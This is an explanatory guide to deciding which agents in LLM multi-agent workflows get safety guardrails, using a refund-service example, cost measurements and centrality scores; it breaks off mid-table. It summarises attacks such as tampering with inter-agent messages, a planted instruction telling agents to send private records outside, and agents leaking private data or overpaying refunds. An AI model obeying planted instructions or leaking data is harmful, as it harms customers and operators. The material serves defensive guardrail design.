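# Ranking agents in LLM multi-agent workflows to decide where to place safety guardrails

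## Agent workflows, guardrails and the placement problem

A multi-agent workflow is a software system in which several language-model agents pass work to one another to answer a single request. Each agent is a language model with a prompt that sets out its role and often tools, such as a database query or a payment function. Developers have built such workflows for customer support, software development, financial trading and medical consultation.

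Because one agent's output becomes another agent's input, a mistake or a malicious instruction can spread far from where it entered. The usual defence is a guardrail, a run-time check that inspects an input, message, action or output and can block, correct or escalate it. Guarding every agent takes time, costs money and triggers false alarms, so an operator may be able to guard only some of them. One way to choose which agents to guard is to rank them by how much depends on each one.

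### How designers arrange agents

An activation is one call to an agent during a run, and a run may activate the same agent several times. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) calls the ordered series of activated agents the activation flow. Four arrangements of agents are common, and they differ in how much the activation flow varies between requests.

In a sequential workflow, agents run in a fixed order and each passes its output to the next. *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025), which covers Google's toolkit for building agents, compares this to an assembly line. In its example, one agent extracts the text of a PDF, the next pulls structured data from the text, and the last writes a summary. The operator knows before the run which agents will act and in what order.

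In a router workflow, the first agent reads the request and chooses which agents should handle it. Saboo's example is a support desk that sends invoice questions to a billing specialist and faults to technical support. In the version Giloni and colleagues studied, the router selects one of several fixed chains of agents and plays no further part. An agent's importance therefore depends on the request, since the billing specialist has no effect on a question about a broken device.

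In an orchestrator workflow, one agent stays in charge throughout. It calls another agent, receives the result, and decides what to call next. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), this makes the orchestrator an information bottleneck, because one agent's findings that are relevant to another's work must pass through it, and important details are often lost after several handoffs.

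In hierarchical workflows, orchestrators direct other orchestrators. Giloni and colleagues tested an eight-agent example from a tutorial for LangGraph, a framework for building workflows. Its top-level orchestrator passes the request to a research team or a writing team, each with its own orchestrator and two or three workers. Production systems often combine patterns, as Anthropic notes, so a pattern's name is only a rough guide to which agents matter.

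### A refund service and one false record

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a customer-service workflow with five agents, each of which had only the records or authority its role required. For example, a refund service might have the same five roles. The customer-facing agent talks to the customer, the database agent looks up orders, the policy agent finds the rule that applies, and the transaction agent issues payments. The supervisor collects their reports and decides whether to approve the refund.

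A channel is a directed link along which one agent sends messages to another. Suppose the supervisor acts as an orchestrator, so that the other four agents exchange messages only with it. The service then has eight channels, one to and one from the supervisor for each of these four agents.

| Channel | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Customer-facing → supervisor | Order number and reason for the request |
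| Supervisor → customer-facing | The decision, to be put into a reply |
| Supervisor → database | A request for the order record |
| Database → supervisor | Price and delivery date |
| Supervisor → policy | The facts of the case |
| Policy → supervisor | The rule, and whether the case meets it |
| Supervisor → transaction | An instruction to pay a given sum |
| Transaction → supervisor | Confirmation of payment |

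In an illustrative example, a customer wants a refund on headphones that cost $180 and arrived 47 days ago. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The customer-facing agent passes the order number to the supervisor, which asks the database agent for the record. The database agent reports the price and delivery date. The supervisor sends these to the policy agent, which replies that the return window has closed. The supervisor then denies the refund, and the customer-facing agent writes a polite refusal. The request involves seven activations over six channels, and the transaction agent never runs.

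If the stored record instead gives a delivery date 35 days too late, the headphones appear to have arrived 12 days ago. The database agent reports the record accurately, the policy agent correctly applies the 30-day rule and finds the return eligible, the supervisor approves it, the transaction agent pays out $180, and the customer-facing agent confirms the refund. The shop loses $180 even though all five agents did their jobs properly. The error entered through the database agent, not the transaction agent that paid the refund, and no later message looks out of place.

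A clerk's typing error or an attacker could produce such a record. Bad content can also enter through the customer's own message, an agent that an attacker has taken over, or tampering with messages in transit. Li and colleagues intercepted one channel at a time, replaced its messages with relevant but false ones, and let the rest of the workflow run normally. In their example, rewriting the database agent's message turned a correct denial into an approval. They also found that downstream agents treated database reports as facts but accepted content from the customer-facing agent less readily. The customer-service tests used 20 synthetic cases, which are enough to show the mechanism but give little indication of how often it would affect a real shop.

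Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, describe this kind of spread with an equation from manufacturing, where a fault at one station on a production line carries through to later stations. They divide a run into stages and give each stage k a state xₖ, a list of numbers that tracks how variation in the work carries from stage to stage. Without the terms for ordinary input and random noise, the equation is

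xₖ = Fₖ xₖ₋₁ + Hₖ zₖ

Here zₖ is a new error at stage k, Hₖ determines how the error enters the state, and Fₖ determines how much of the previous stage's variation survives. In their example, a web-search agent returns the wrong pair for a question about which two capitals are furthest apart. The state has three components, for retrieval, reasoning and verification. With their illustrative matrices, a retrieval error of size 1 enters as (1, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying by F for the next stage gives (0.9, 0.45, 0.32), so nine-tenths of the retrieval error remains and the reasoning component has grown by half. A stage that independently checked the retrieved fact would have smaller entries in F, and the error would shrink. The refund service has no such stage, because the policy agent cannot look up delivery dates.

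### What guardrails inspect and how they respond

A guardrail can sit at several points in the refund service. It can check the customer's message before the first agent acts on it, for example to catch an instruction to ignore the returns policy. It can check a tool result, such as a record from the database, or a message between agents, such as the database agent's report to the supervisor. A guardrail on actions checks the payment call and its arguments before any money moves. A guardrail on the final output checks the reply to the customer, for example to stop it from revealing someone else's address.

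Some of these checks are ordinary code. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses code wherever a rule is exact, such as which agents may write to which others, and a language model where the check has to judge meaning. In its example, a database result contains a planted instruction to send private records to an outsider. A model-based check can catch the instruction before the database agent reads it, and a coded rule can refuse any message sent directly from the database agent to the email service.

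When a check fires, the system can respond in several ways. Kachuee and colleagues allow four responses: let the event through, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, pause until the user confirms, or block the event. If checks disagree about an event, the strictest response applies. Giloni and colleagues used guardrails that rewrite toxic text in up to three rounds. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check on a tool can reject a call with a message or raise an error. The toolkit can also pause a run for human approval, save its state and resume after the decision. Saboo recommends human authorisation for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, such as financial transactions.

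The response has to suit the fault. Asking the database agent to try again does not help if the stored record is wrong, because it will read the same record again. Blocking its message leaves the supervisor without a delivery date, and if the alarm was false, an honest customer does not get a refund.

According to *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit run by default only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. In the refund service, the customer-facing agent fills both roles. The guardrails therefore check an ordinary request and a courteous confirmation, but not the false delivery date passed along between them. OpenAI advises developers who need more than this to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which here is the payment function. Even there, a check that compared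 only the order number and the amount would let the refund through, because both are correct. The check would also need a second source for the delivery date, such as the courier's records.

### The placement problem

In the placement problem, the operator can check at most k of the workflow's n agents, where k is the budget. L(S) is the expected loss, over the requests the service is likely to receive, when the checks cover the set of agents S. The goal is to find the set S that minimizes L(S) within the budget while keeping clean utility acceptable. Clean utility is task performance when nobody is attacking, and false alarms can lower it.

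In a small system, the operator could try every set of agents to guard. Five agents and two checks give ten possible sets, but twenty agents and five checks give 15,504, and the operator would have to test each one on many requests. A ranking avoids this search because the operator can give every agent one score and guard the top k. Li and colleagues rank channels in the same way and protect the highest-scoring fraction b, rounded up to a whole number of channels. With a budget of 20%, the refund service, which has eight channels, gets two checks.

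A weakness of the shortcut is that two high-ranking agents may need checking for the same reason. The database agent reports the delivery date, and the supervisor repeats it to the policy agent. If a check on the database agent already catches a false date, a similar check on the supervisor adds little. A check on the policy agent might do more good, because that agent can fail in a different way, by misreading the rules. Zhang and colleagues account for overlap by selecting observation points that complement one another under a monitoring budget. But they aim to trace failures to their source, and a set of points that is good for diagnosis may not be the best set for stopping harm during a run.

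Careful guardrail placement helps only if harm is unevenly spread across channels. In the customer-service tests, Li and colleagues found that the 20% of channels with the highest attack success rates accounted for 59% of successful attacks. They attribute this imbalance to the way the workflow divides decisive facts among roles. When every agent has the same information, as in a debate among identical agents over one question, other agents can often correct a corrupted message, so the choice of which channel to guard matters less.

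Placing a detector is a separate task from building one. Li and colleagues describe their method as an allocation layer, which determines where a defence should run, not how it recognises an attack. They paired it with a detector that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message's claims. Running that detector on every channel prevented only 34.0% of attacks. A better ranking cannot stop attacks that the detector misses, but ranking still matters because even an excellent detector is of little use on an agent whose output hardly affects the decision to pay.

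### Where the question came from

Network analysts ranked nodes long before language-model agents existed. They used centrality measures to score a node's importance from the pattern of links alone, for example by counting how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Engineers of wireless sensor networks used a stricter test, calling a node critical if its failure would split the network into disconnected parts. In the refund service, only the supervisor is critical by that test. The database agent is not, because the other four agents would stay connected if it failed, but the false refund entered through it.

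Feature-importance methods in machine learning estimate which parts of an input drove a model's prediction. LIME, one of the best known, perturbs the input and measures how the prediction changes. Giloni and colleagues apply this idea to agent workflows, treating the whole workflow as the model and its agents as the features.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, had already applied a similar idea to teams. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, define an agent's importance as the change in the team's reward when that agent acts at random. Repeatedly testing every agent at every step would take too long, so they train a second set of agents to choose whose actions to randomise at each step. They reward the second set for randomising as many actions as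 possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level, so an agent whose actions are seldom randomised must be important. Across seven tasks, attacks on the agents this method picked out were 14% to 289% more effective than attacks guided by the comparison methods.

Giloni and colleagues judged this line of work unsuitable for language-model workflows because it depends heavily on a reward measure and its analysis is too slow to run while a request is waiting. In October 2025 they presented CAIR (Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker), which replaces an agent's output with a plausible but different one and measures how much the final output changes. The size of this change is the agent's influence, whether or not the change is harmful. CAIR was the first method they knew of for ranking language-model agents by influence.

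## Measure the cost of checking every agent

Before ranking its agents, an operator should find out whether it can check all of them. If checking every agent is quick and cheap and rarely disturbs honest users, ranking them only adds work and leaves some unguarded.

### How to calculate the added delay

A check slows a run only if a later step waits for its result. In a sequential workflow, every check makes the next step wait. When agents run in parallel, the finishing time depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, so a check on a shorter chain may add no delay.

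Suppose m checks lie on the longest chain and each takes t seconds. A share f of them raise an alarm, and each alarm costs another r seconds while the system corrects the output and checks it again. The average added delay D is then

D = m × (t + f × r)

When attacks are rare, almost all alarms are false, so f is close to the false-alarm rate.

Adding checks can change which chain is longest. If two agents work side by side for 6 and 5 seconds, and a 2-second check follows the faster one, the wait grows by 1 second, from 6 to 7. An operator therefore has to include the checks when working out the longest chain. The computing bill is simpler, because every check costs money whether or not anything waits for it.

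### What researchers have measured

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a 4-billion-parameter guard model that judges each tool call before the agent makes it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel. Each check took about 600 milliseconds and a task needed 4.22 checks on average, so checking took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time. Each task used a single agent, so this doesn't include time spent checking messages between agents.

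The same tests show how a guard can create extra work for the agent. With another guard, ShieldAgent-THU, each task needed 5.86 checks, which took 5.25 seconds, or 12.04% of the total time. Based on these percentages, the agent's own work took about 32 seconds per task with StepGuard and 38 seconds with ShieldAgent-THU, a difference that timing the guard alone would miss. False alarms are a likely reason. ShieldAgent-THU wrongly flagged 58% of safe examples in a separate test, and a blocked call sends the agent back to try something else.

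Checks that also cover messages between agents can take longer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *QuadSentinel*, a guard whose four components track the state of the run, test it against written policies, score each agent's riskiness and make the final decision. They timed it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Without a guard, the tasks took 10,699 seconds, and QuadSentinel added 33% to that. Two earlier guards, ShieldAgent (unrelated to ShieldAgent-THU) and GuardAgent, added 62% and 124%. GuardAgent was slowest because it writes and runs new code for every check.

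The added delay and the added computation can differ widely. QuadSentinel increased running time by a third but increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, by 95%. Yang and colleagues designed its components to read a lot and write little, and a language model reads text much faster than it writes it. An operator who pays by the token would pay nearly twice as much.

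*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps overhead low by checking agents without language-model calls. It turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then finds the replies that least resemble the rest, and the system cuts off the agents that wrote them. A three-round run took 0.56 minutes instead of 0.53, about two seconds more. In one test, where agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions, attack success fell from 42.3% to 23.7%. The method suits teams in which every agent answers the same question. It fits the refund service less well, because the five agents there write different things even when nothing is wrong, and a false delivery date looks like any other date.

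Giloni and colleagues warn that guarding every model call could triple a workflow's running time. Their toxicity suite, for example, makes 11 model calls for each output, one for each type of harmful content, such as hate speech, self-harm or dangerous instructions. If any check finds harmful content, the suite starts rewriting the output, using mild, moderate and strong correction prompts. If it repeated all 11 checks after every rewrite, an output that stayed toxic throughout would need 47 model calls. The first 11 would be the initial checks, and each of the three rounds would add one rewrite and 11 more checks. The checks ran on GPT-4o, the same model the agents used, although each check required only a yes-or-no answer.

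### Why these figures do not form a league table

The studies report overhead in different units, so the table converts their results to added time as a share of the agents' own working time. It leaves out the warning about tripling because that is not a measurement.

| Guard | What it checks | Measured by | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Every agent's reply | Miao and colleagues | 6% |
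| StepGuard | Every tool call | Zheng and colleagues | 8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | Every tool call | Zheng and colleagues | 14% |
| QuadSentinel | Messages and actions | Yang and colleagues | 33% |
| ShieldAgent | Tool calls | Yang and colleagues | 62% |
| GuardAgent | One agent's inputs and outputs | Yang and colleagues | 124% |

Even in the same unit, results from different studies are not comparable. Percentage overhead depends on how slow the agents are. In the StepGuard test, the agent worked for nearly 8 seconds per check, which made a 0.6-second check look small. If the agent had needed only 1 second between tool calls, the same check would have added 60% to the running time. The guards also ran on different models and looked for different things.

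A low overhead figure may also reflect weak protection. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that attack benchmarks have no universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. Comparisons are safest between guards that one team tested under the same conditions, but an operator still has to repeat the measurement on its own workflow.

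### False alarms can cost more than delay

A guard that adds little delay can still stop agents from finishing harmless tasks. Kachuee and colleagues compared guards on such tasks, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6-Terra. The agents scored 50.0% without a guard, 48.4% with MAS-Guard, and 25.5% with AgentDoG, a model that audits an agent's sequence of actions.

The damage also depends on the task. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, performance on AgentDojo's harmless tasks was about the same with StepGuard (90.7%) as without a guard (89.7%). On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, completion fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Of the 307 StepGuard false alarms the researchers reviewed, 44% involved legitimate uses of sensitive tools. A refund service makes such calls routinely, because every legitimate refund ends in a payment.

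### Ways to make full coverage cheaper

An operator that finds full coverage too slow can try to make the checks cheaper before giving up on some agents.

One option is a smaller model trained for the job, such as StepGuard, which started from a general 4-billion-parameter model. On AgentDojo, 25.1% of attacks succeeded with no guard, 12.3% with a general model of that size and family as the guard, and 1.2% with StepGuard, so a check that takes less compute can still be effective.

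A small model can also pass its doubtful cases to a larger one. QuadSentinel uses GPT-4o-mini for the first decision and sends only denials to the larger GPT-4o, so most events need only the smaller model. When Yang and colleagues replaced this arrangement with a single referee, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 34.1% of safe cases, but the share of unsafe cases caught rose from 85.2% to 100%. The second check removes false alarms but also overrules some correct denials, and it can't catch an attack that the small model approves.

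Running checks in parallel cuts delay but not the number of model calls. MAS-Guard runs all the checks that apply to an event at the same time, so the delay is only as long as the slowest check. It also has an optional deadline for each event, but if time runs out, it cancels the remaining checks and lets the event through. That may be acceptable for a polite reply to a customer, but a service handling a payment should wait for the checks to finish or refuse the payment.

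Rules can also limit a check to the events where it is relevant. MAS-Guard lists the event types and conditions to which each of its local checks applies. One check judges whether the user's request supports a tool call, and it runs only on calls that can change something. In the refund service, it would run on the payment and skip the order lookup. Unlike a ranking, which drops useful checks to save time, such a rule drops only checks that have nothing to judge.

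Skipping some checks can improve accuracy. QuadSentinel normally evaluates only the 10% of its policy conditions most relevant to an event, plus any that its rules tie to the tool in use. When Yang and colleagues made it evaluate every condition, it caught no more unsafe cases than before, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 7.4%.

Checks written in ordinary code need even less compute, but they stop fewer attacks. Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard with only its coded rules, which check message routes, formats and permitted capabilities. These rules reduced attack success from 27.1% to 26.4%, while the full system reduced it to 4.8%. Most of the attacks in these tests used permitted routes and formats, so the rules did not block them. Coded rules are still worth having because they need almost no compute.

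### The refund service with a cheap and an expensive check

An approved refund takes nine activations: four of the supervisor, two of the customer-facing agent, and one each of the database, policy and transaction agents. Each step waits for the one before it, so all nine checks add to the total run time. The following numbers are illustrative. Each activation takes 3 seconds, so the unguarded run takes 27 seconds. Checks raise a false alarm 2% of the time, and each false alarm adds a 3-second rewrite and another check.

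The fast check is a small classifier that takes 0.1 seconds. The slow check asks a language model 11 questions about each output, as the toxicity suite does, but its questions are about refund errors. Each question takes 1 second.

| Check on all nine outputs | Time per check | Checking | Average cost of false alarms | Total added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 5% |
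| 11 questions in parallel | 1 s | 9 s | 0.7 s | 9.7 s | 36% |
| 11 questions in sequence | 11 s | 99 s | 2.5 s | 101.5 s | 376% |

The classifier's delay is short enough to guard every agent. Asking the 11 questions in sequence makes the service almost unusable. Asking them in parallel cuts the delay by nine-tenths but still requires 99 model calls per refund.

The averages don't show how false alarms affect individual customers. If each check has a false-alarm rate of f and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With nine checks and a 2% rate, that is 17%, or about one honest refund request in six. A rewrite delays such a customer by a few seconds, but a block would deny them the refund.

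Neither check would catch the false delivery date without the courier's records. It makes sense to compare only the database agent's report with those records, since no other message introduces a new delivery date in the run. Full coverage therefore means running only the relevant checks on each output.

### When to check everything

Checking every agent is the better choice when the added delay and the false alarms across the whole run are acceptable, and the extra checks prevent more loss than they cost. The extra checks are those beyond the best partial coverage. If each of the 11 questions costs a tenth of a cent, checking all nine outputs costs 9.9 cents per refund, and checking only the database agent costs 1.1 cents. The other eight checks cost 8.8 cents, so they pay for themselves if they stop one more false $180 refund in about every 2,000 refunds. Full coverage is easier to justify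 when a single failure could cost far more than $180.

An operator can run every check without letting any of them intervene. MAS-Guard's shadow mode does this by recording what each check would have decided but letting the event through. After a week of ordinary traffic, the operator would know how often the checks flag legitimate requests and how long they take. The operator would still have to estimate the time for corrections separately, because shadow mode never triggers them.

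Guarding only some agents becomes necessary when the checks are still too slow, expensive or disruptive after these savings. Giloni and colleagues found that guarding only the top-ranked half of agents saved time. If the refund service can accept 5 seconds of added delay, it can run the 11 parallel questions on only four of the nine outputs. The supervisor runs four times in each approved refund, so guarding it would use all four checks, while guarding the database, policy and transaction agents together would use three.

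## Decide what makes an agent critical

A check on a busy agent does not necessarily prevent much loss. The supervisor may therefore not be the best place for the four checks, even though every message passes through it.

### Four quantities that a ranking can confuse

CAIR scores an agent's influence by changes in the final output's wording and in which agents run and in what order. Neither kind of change tracks harm. A curt refusal and a warm one differ a lot in wording but cost the shop about the same. Changing "$180" to "$1,800" adds only two characters but could cost it much more. Giloni and colleagues suggest extending CAIR in future work to assess risk based on agent failures.

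Criticality is how much harm results if a bad output gets through. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, bases the risk of an agent's actions on their scope, whether they can be reversed, and how much the agent decides for itself. It also distinguishes agents that only read data from agents that can change it. By these criteria, the transaction agent is the most dangerous in the refund service. But ranking agents by permissions alone would understate the criticality of the database agent, which only reads data but can still cause a wrongful payment by passing on a false date.

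The chance of a bad output depends on ordinary mistakes and on exposure, which is how easily bad content can reach an agent or arise there. Li and colleagues keep exposure separate from criticality, because few attackers may be able to reach the most damaging channels. For example, anyone can write to the customer-facing agent, but corrupting the policy agent's sources requires write access to a curated knowledge base. An operator can estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes by auditing past runs, but those runs are a poor guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Rare faults also require large samples. If 300 runs contain no faults, the true rate could still be about 1%.

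A guardrail's chance of catching the fault depends on both the fault and the check. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared ways of detecting private data in text that agents produce. Searching for planted marker strings found 8% of leaks, and adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. A language model found 93%. The first two methods missed most leaks because the private data had been paraphrased and no longer matched any pattern.

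A guardrail must also act on the faults it detects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automated quality gate for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. Yet the language model that scored the conversations often detected such problems, writing 114 notes about wrong carts or mishandled order confirmations in a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. This was one company's system, and better use of the model's notes might have caught many of the defects. The relevant figure for placement is the chance that the whole guardrail, including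 its response, stops the fault.

### Estimate the harm that each check prevents

Suppose p is the chance that an agent produces a bad output during a run, h is the average loss if that output gets through, and c is the chance that the guardrail catches it in time to prevent the loss. If guarding the agent takes m checks per run, the harm prevented per check, V, is

V = (p × c × h) / m

The formula has no separate term for influence because influence matters only when a changed output leads to a loss, and h already accounts for that. The average in h includes bad outputs that cause no loss. For example, if two-thirds of false delivery dates lead to a wrongful $180 refund and the rest cause no loss, h is $120.

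The table applies the formula to an approved refund. The numbers are illustrative, and influence runs from 0 to 1. The database agent's check compares delivery dates with the courier's records.

| Agent | Influence | Chance of bad output (p) | Average loss (h) | Chance of catching it (c) | Checks (m) | Harm prevented per check (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing | 0.9 | 1% | $5 | 80% | 2 | 2¢ |
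| Supervisor | 0.7 | 0.2% | $150 | 50% | 4 | 3.8¢ |
| Policy | 0.5 | 0.5% | $90 | 60% | 1 | 27¢ |
| Database | 0.4 | 1% | $120 | 70% | 1 | 84¢ |
| Transaction | 0.1 | 0.2% | $180 | 95% | 1 | 34¢ |

The customer-facing agent has the most influence because it writes the reply, but checks on it prevent the least harm. Putting all four checks on the supervisor prevents 15 cents of loss per refund. Guarding the database, policy and transaction agents takes three checks and prevents about $1.45.

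Ranking by loss alone would put the transaction agent first, even though a check on the database agent prevents more than twice as much harm. The database check's advantage depends on the courier's records. Without them, the check might catch only 5% of false dates, such as deliveries dated before the order. It would then prevent 6 cents of loss, making the transaction agent the best place for a check.

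A check also has to prevent more loss than it costs. In the earlier example, each check cost 1.1 cents to run and raised a false alarm 2% of the time. If each false alarm takes 50 cents of staff time to resolve, false alarms add an average of 1 cent per check, bringing the total to 2.1 cents. Checks on the customer-facing agent prevent only 2 cents of loss each, so they lose money.

The formula makes several assumptions:

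- Each fault is separate. If two checks would catch the same fault, adding their values counts the prevented loss twice.
- The guardrail is as likely to catch an expensive fault as a cheap one. The ordering agent's quality gate suggests otherwise. Its scoring model was better at catching a reply in the wrong language than an error in the customer's cart.
- Placing a check does not change where faults occur. Attackers may move to an unguarded agent.
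- The average loss is what matters. This is reasonable for a shop that handles thousands of small refunds, but an operator that one failure could ruin may prefer to rank agents by their worst plausible loss.

### Harm that the final reply does not show

Suppose the transaction agent pays $1,800 instead of $180 and reports only that the payment went through. The customer-facing agent then writes the same confirmation as it would for a correct payment. A measure based on this final text would give the error no influence, although the shop has lost $1,620.

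Such errors occur in tests of real agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. It also compares a coding agent that fails because of a syntax error with one that fails by deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a project's version history. A benchmark that records only success or failure would score both the same.

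Agents can also leak private data without it appearing in the final output. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete record to another agent. They ran two-agent teams on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (42%), the final output was clean but private data leaked through messages between the agents or their shared memory. These made up about 60% of the runs with any leak.

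For these figures, El Yagoubi and colleagues counted any private detail that the task did not require, even if it never left the system, so they measured potential harm rather than actual harm. The models they tested were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may leak less.

The same study shows how much a guardrail's location affects what it catches. In tests without an attacker, filtering the final output cut leaks in that output from 48% of runs to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. A smaller experiment applied similar filtering to internal messages and memory, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required agents to share private data.

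To place a check in time, an operator needs to know which action causes the harm. *StepSafe* (2026) defines three points to label in an unsafe run: the earliest action that reveals preparation for harm, the earliest that is itself unsafe, and the earliest that makes the harm real, for example by irreversibly changing something outside the system. Under its labelling rules, a final reply is unsafe only if its own content causes or enables harm. In the refund with the false delivery date, the payment makes the harm real, so a check on the confirmation comes too late.

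### A medical team with two opposite rankings

Even when an operator looks at the right part of a run, the ranking depends on what they measure there. In *Agents That Matter*, a wider study of scoring agents, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited MDTeamGPT, a workflow modelled on a hospital case conference. A triage agent assigns each case to specialist agents, which discuss it for up to six rounds, and a lead physician agent summarises the discussion. A Chain-of-Thought Reviewer stores the specialists' reasoning for use in later cases, and a Safety Reviewer removes harmful or unethical suggestions from the final answer.

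All the agents originally ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B and kept the role's prompt and tools the same. They measured accuracy on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and ethical reasoning on 200 medical ethics questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended.

The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on accuracy and ethics. Switching the Specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement from any single switch. Switching the Safety Reviewer's model reduced accuracy by 0.010 (one question in 100) and the ethics score by 0.08. An operator who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the Safety Reviewer hardly matters.

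Lu and colleagues then switched the models for the Specialist, Triage and Chain-of-Thought Reviewer roles at the same time. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy held steady. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so the benefit came from changing the models, not from removing the roles.

With only 200 questions, chance can easily move a score by 3 points, so the 4-point gain is only suggestive. The audit also measured how well one substitute model performed in each role, not how much harm a bad output would cause, so a clinic could not use these scores directly to place guardrails. But the reversal is a good reason to rank agents by the harm that the guardrails should prevent. For example, a clinic should score its agents on unethical advice if that is its concern, and a shop might need to score them on wrongful refunds.

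### Write down the harm before scoring

An operator should decide what it is ranking before it sees any scores, because otherwise it can easily choose the measure that favours a guardrail it already has. The steps below use the refund service as an example.

1. Describe the harm as an event that someone could count. "The shop pays a refund that its policy does not allow" is specific enough, but "the workflow behaves unsafely" is not. Wrongly refusing an honest customer is a separate harm with its own ranking. The transaction agent comes second in the table above but would come last for wrongful refusals, because it does not run when the supervisor denies a refund.

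2. Choose a metric that records the harm where it happens. For wrongful refunds, this could be the dollars paid against policy per 1,000 requests, which the shop can find by comparing its payments with the courier's records. The wording of the reply is a suitable basis only when the reply itself does the harm, for example by insulting a customer.

3. Decide how to compare different harms. AgentLeak's severity scale gives a leaked diagnosis a weight of 1.0 and a leaked phone number 0.5. If the operator cannot justify a common scale, it can keep separate rankings and reserve some checks for each harm.

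4. Choose the unit to rank. Agents are a suitable unit when one guardrail will cover everything an agent produces. Activations are better when the same agent does both harmless and consequential work. Only the third of the supervisor's four activations tells the transaction agent to pay. If all of the supervisor's losses come from that instruction, one check there prevents the same 15 cents as four checks on the whole agent. Channels are the natural unit when the guardrail inspects messages between particular agents.

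5. Estimate p, c and h as ranges, and see whether the order changes. If the chance of a false database report could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, a check there prevents between 25 cents and $2.52 per refund. At the low end, the policy and transaction agents both overtake the database agent, so the shop should audit more delivery records before it relies on the ranking.

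## Score agents by their position in the communication graph

An operator can rank agents by position using only a diagram of who sends messages to whom, without the audits, test runs and good knowledge of the guardrail needed to estimate the harm that each check prevents. The operator can compute the scores in milliseconds, before the workflow has handled any requests.

The idea comes from studies of human groups. In 1948 Alex Bavelas proposed that people at the centre of a communication network have more influence over the group. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Position affected how groups organised themselves to solve some kinds of problem, but the results were confusing and often contradictory.

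### Draw the graph

In the communication graph, each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents if either can send messages to the other. In the refund service, each pair of opposite channels counts as one link, so the graph has five nodes and four links. The graph is a star, with each link joining the supervisor to one of the other four agents.

The graph should include indirect routes. Two agents that read and write the same memory need a link, because one can pass content to the other without sending a message. The graph should also show every channel the code permits, not only those that appear in the logs. If every refund request in a week were refused, a graph drawn from that week's logs would leave out the transaction agent, which runs only after an approval.

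It is harder to decide whether links should have a direction, because treating every link as two-way keeps the arithmetic simple but discards the order in which agents act. The examples below start with two-way links and then show what changes when messages flow in only one direction.

### Four measures of position

Let n be the number of agents. Each of the first three measures runs from 0 to 1, so scores from workflows of different sizes are comparable.

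Degree centrality is the share of the other agents to which an agent has a direct link. If agent i has kᵢ links, then

D(i) = kᵢ / (n − 1)

Freeman interprets degree as an agent's potential for communication activity.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. For agents s and t, let g(s,t) be the number of shortest paths between them and gᵢ(s,t) the number of those that pass through agent i. Then

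B(i) = [2 / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ gᵢ(s,t) / g(s,t)

where the sum covers every pair of agents other than i. Freeman interprets this as potential for control, because whoever sits between two others can withhold or distort what passes between them.

Closeness centrality is high when an agent is few steps from everyone else. If d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j, then

C(i) = (n − 1) / Σ d(i,j)

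Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to agents that are themselves well connected. Each agent's score x is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

xᵢ = (1/λ) × Σ xⱼ

The sum covers the agents linked to i, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents are linked. To compute the scores, every agent starts with a score of 1. Each round adds the neighbours' scores to the agent's own, then rescales all the scores so that the largest is 1. The rounds repeat until the scores stop changing.

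### A star and a chain of five agents

The table gives the scores for a star and for a chain that links A1 through A5 in order. The sum adds degree, betweenness and closeness.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Sum | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, hub | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
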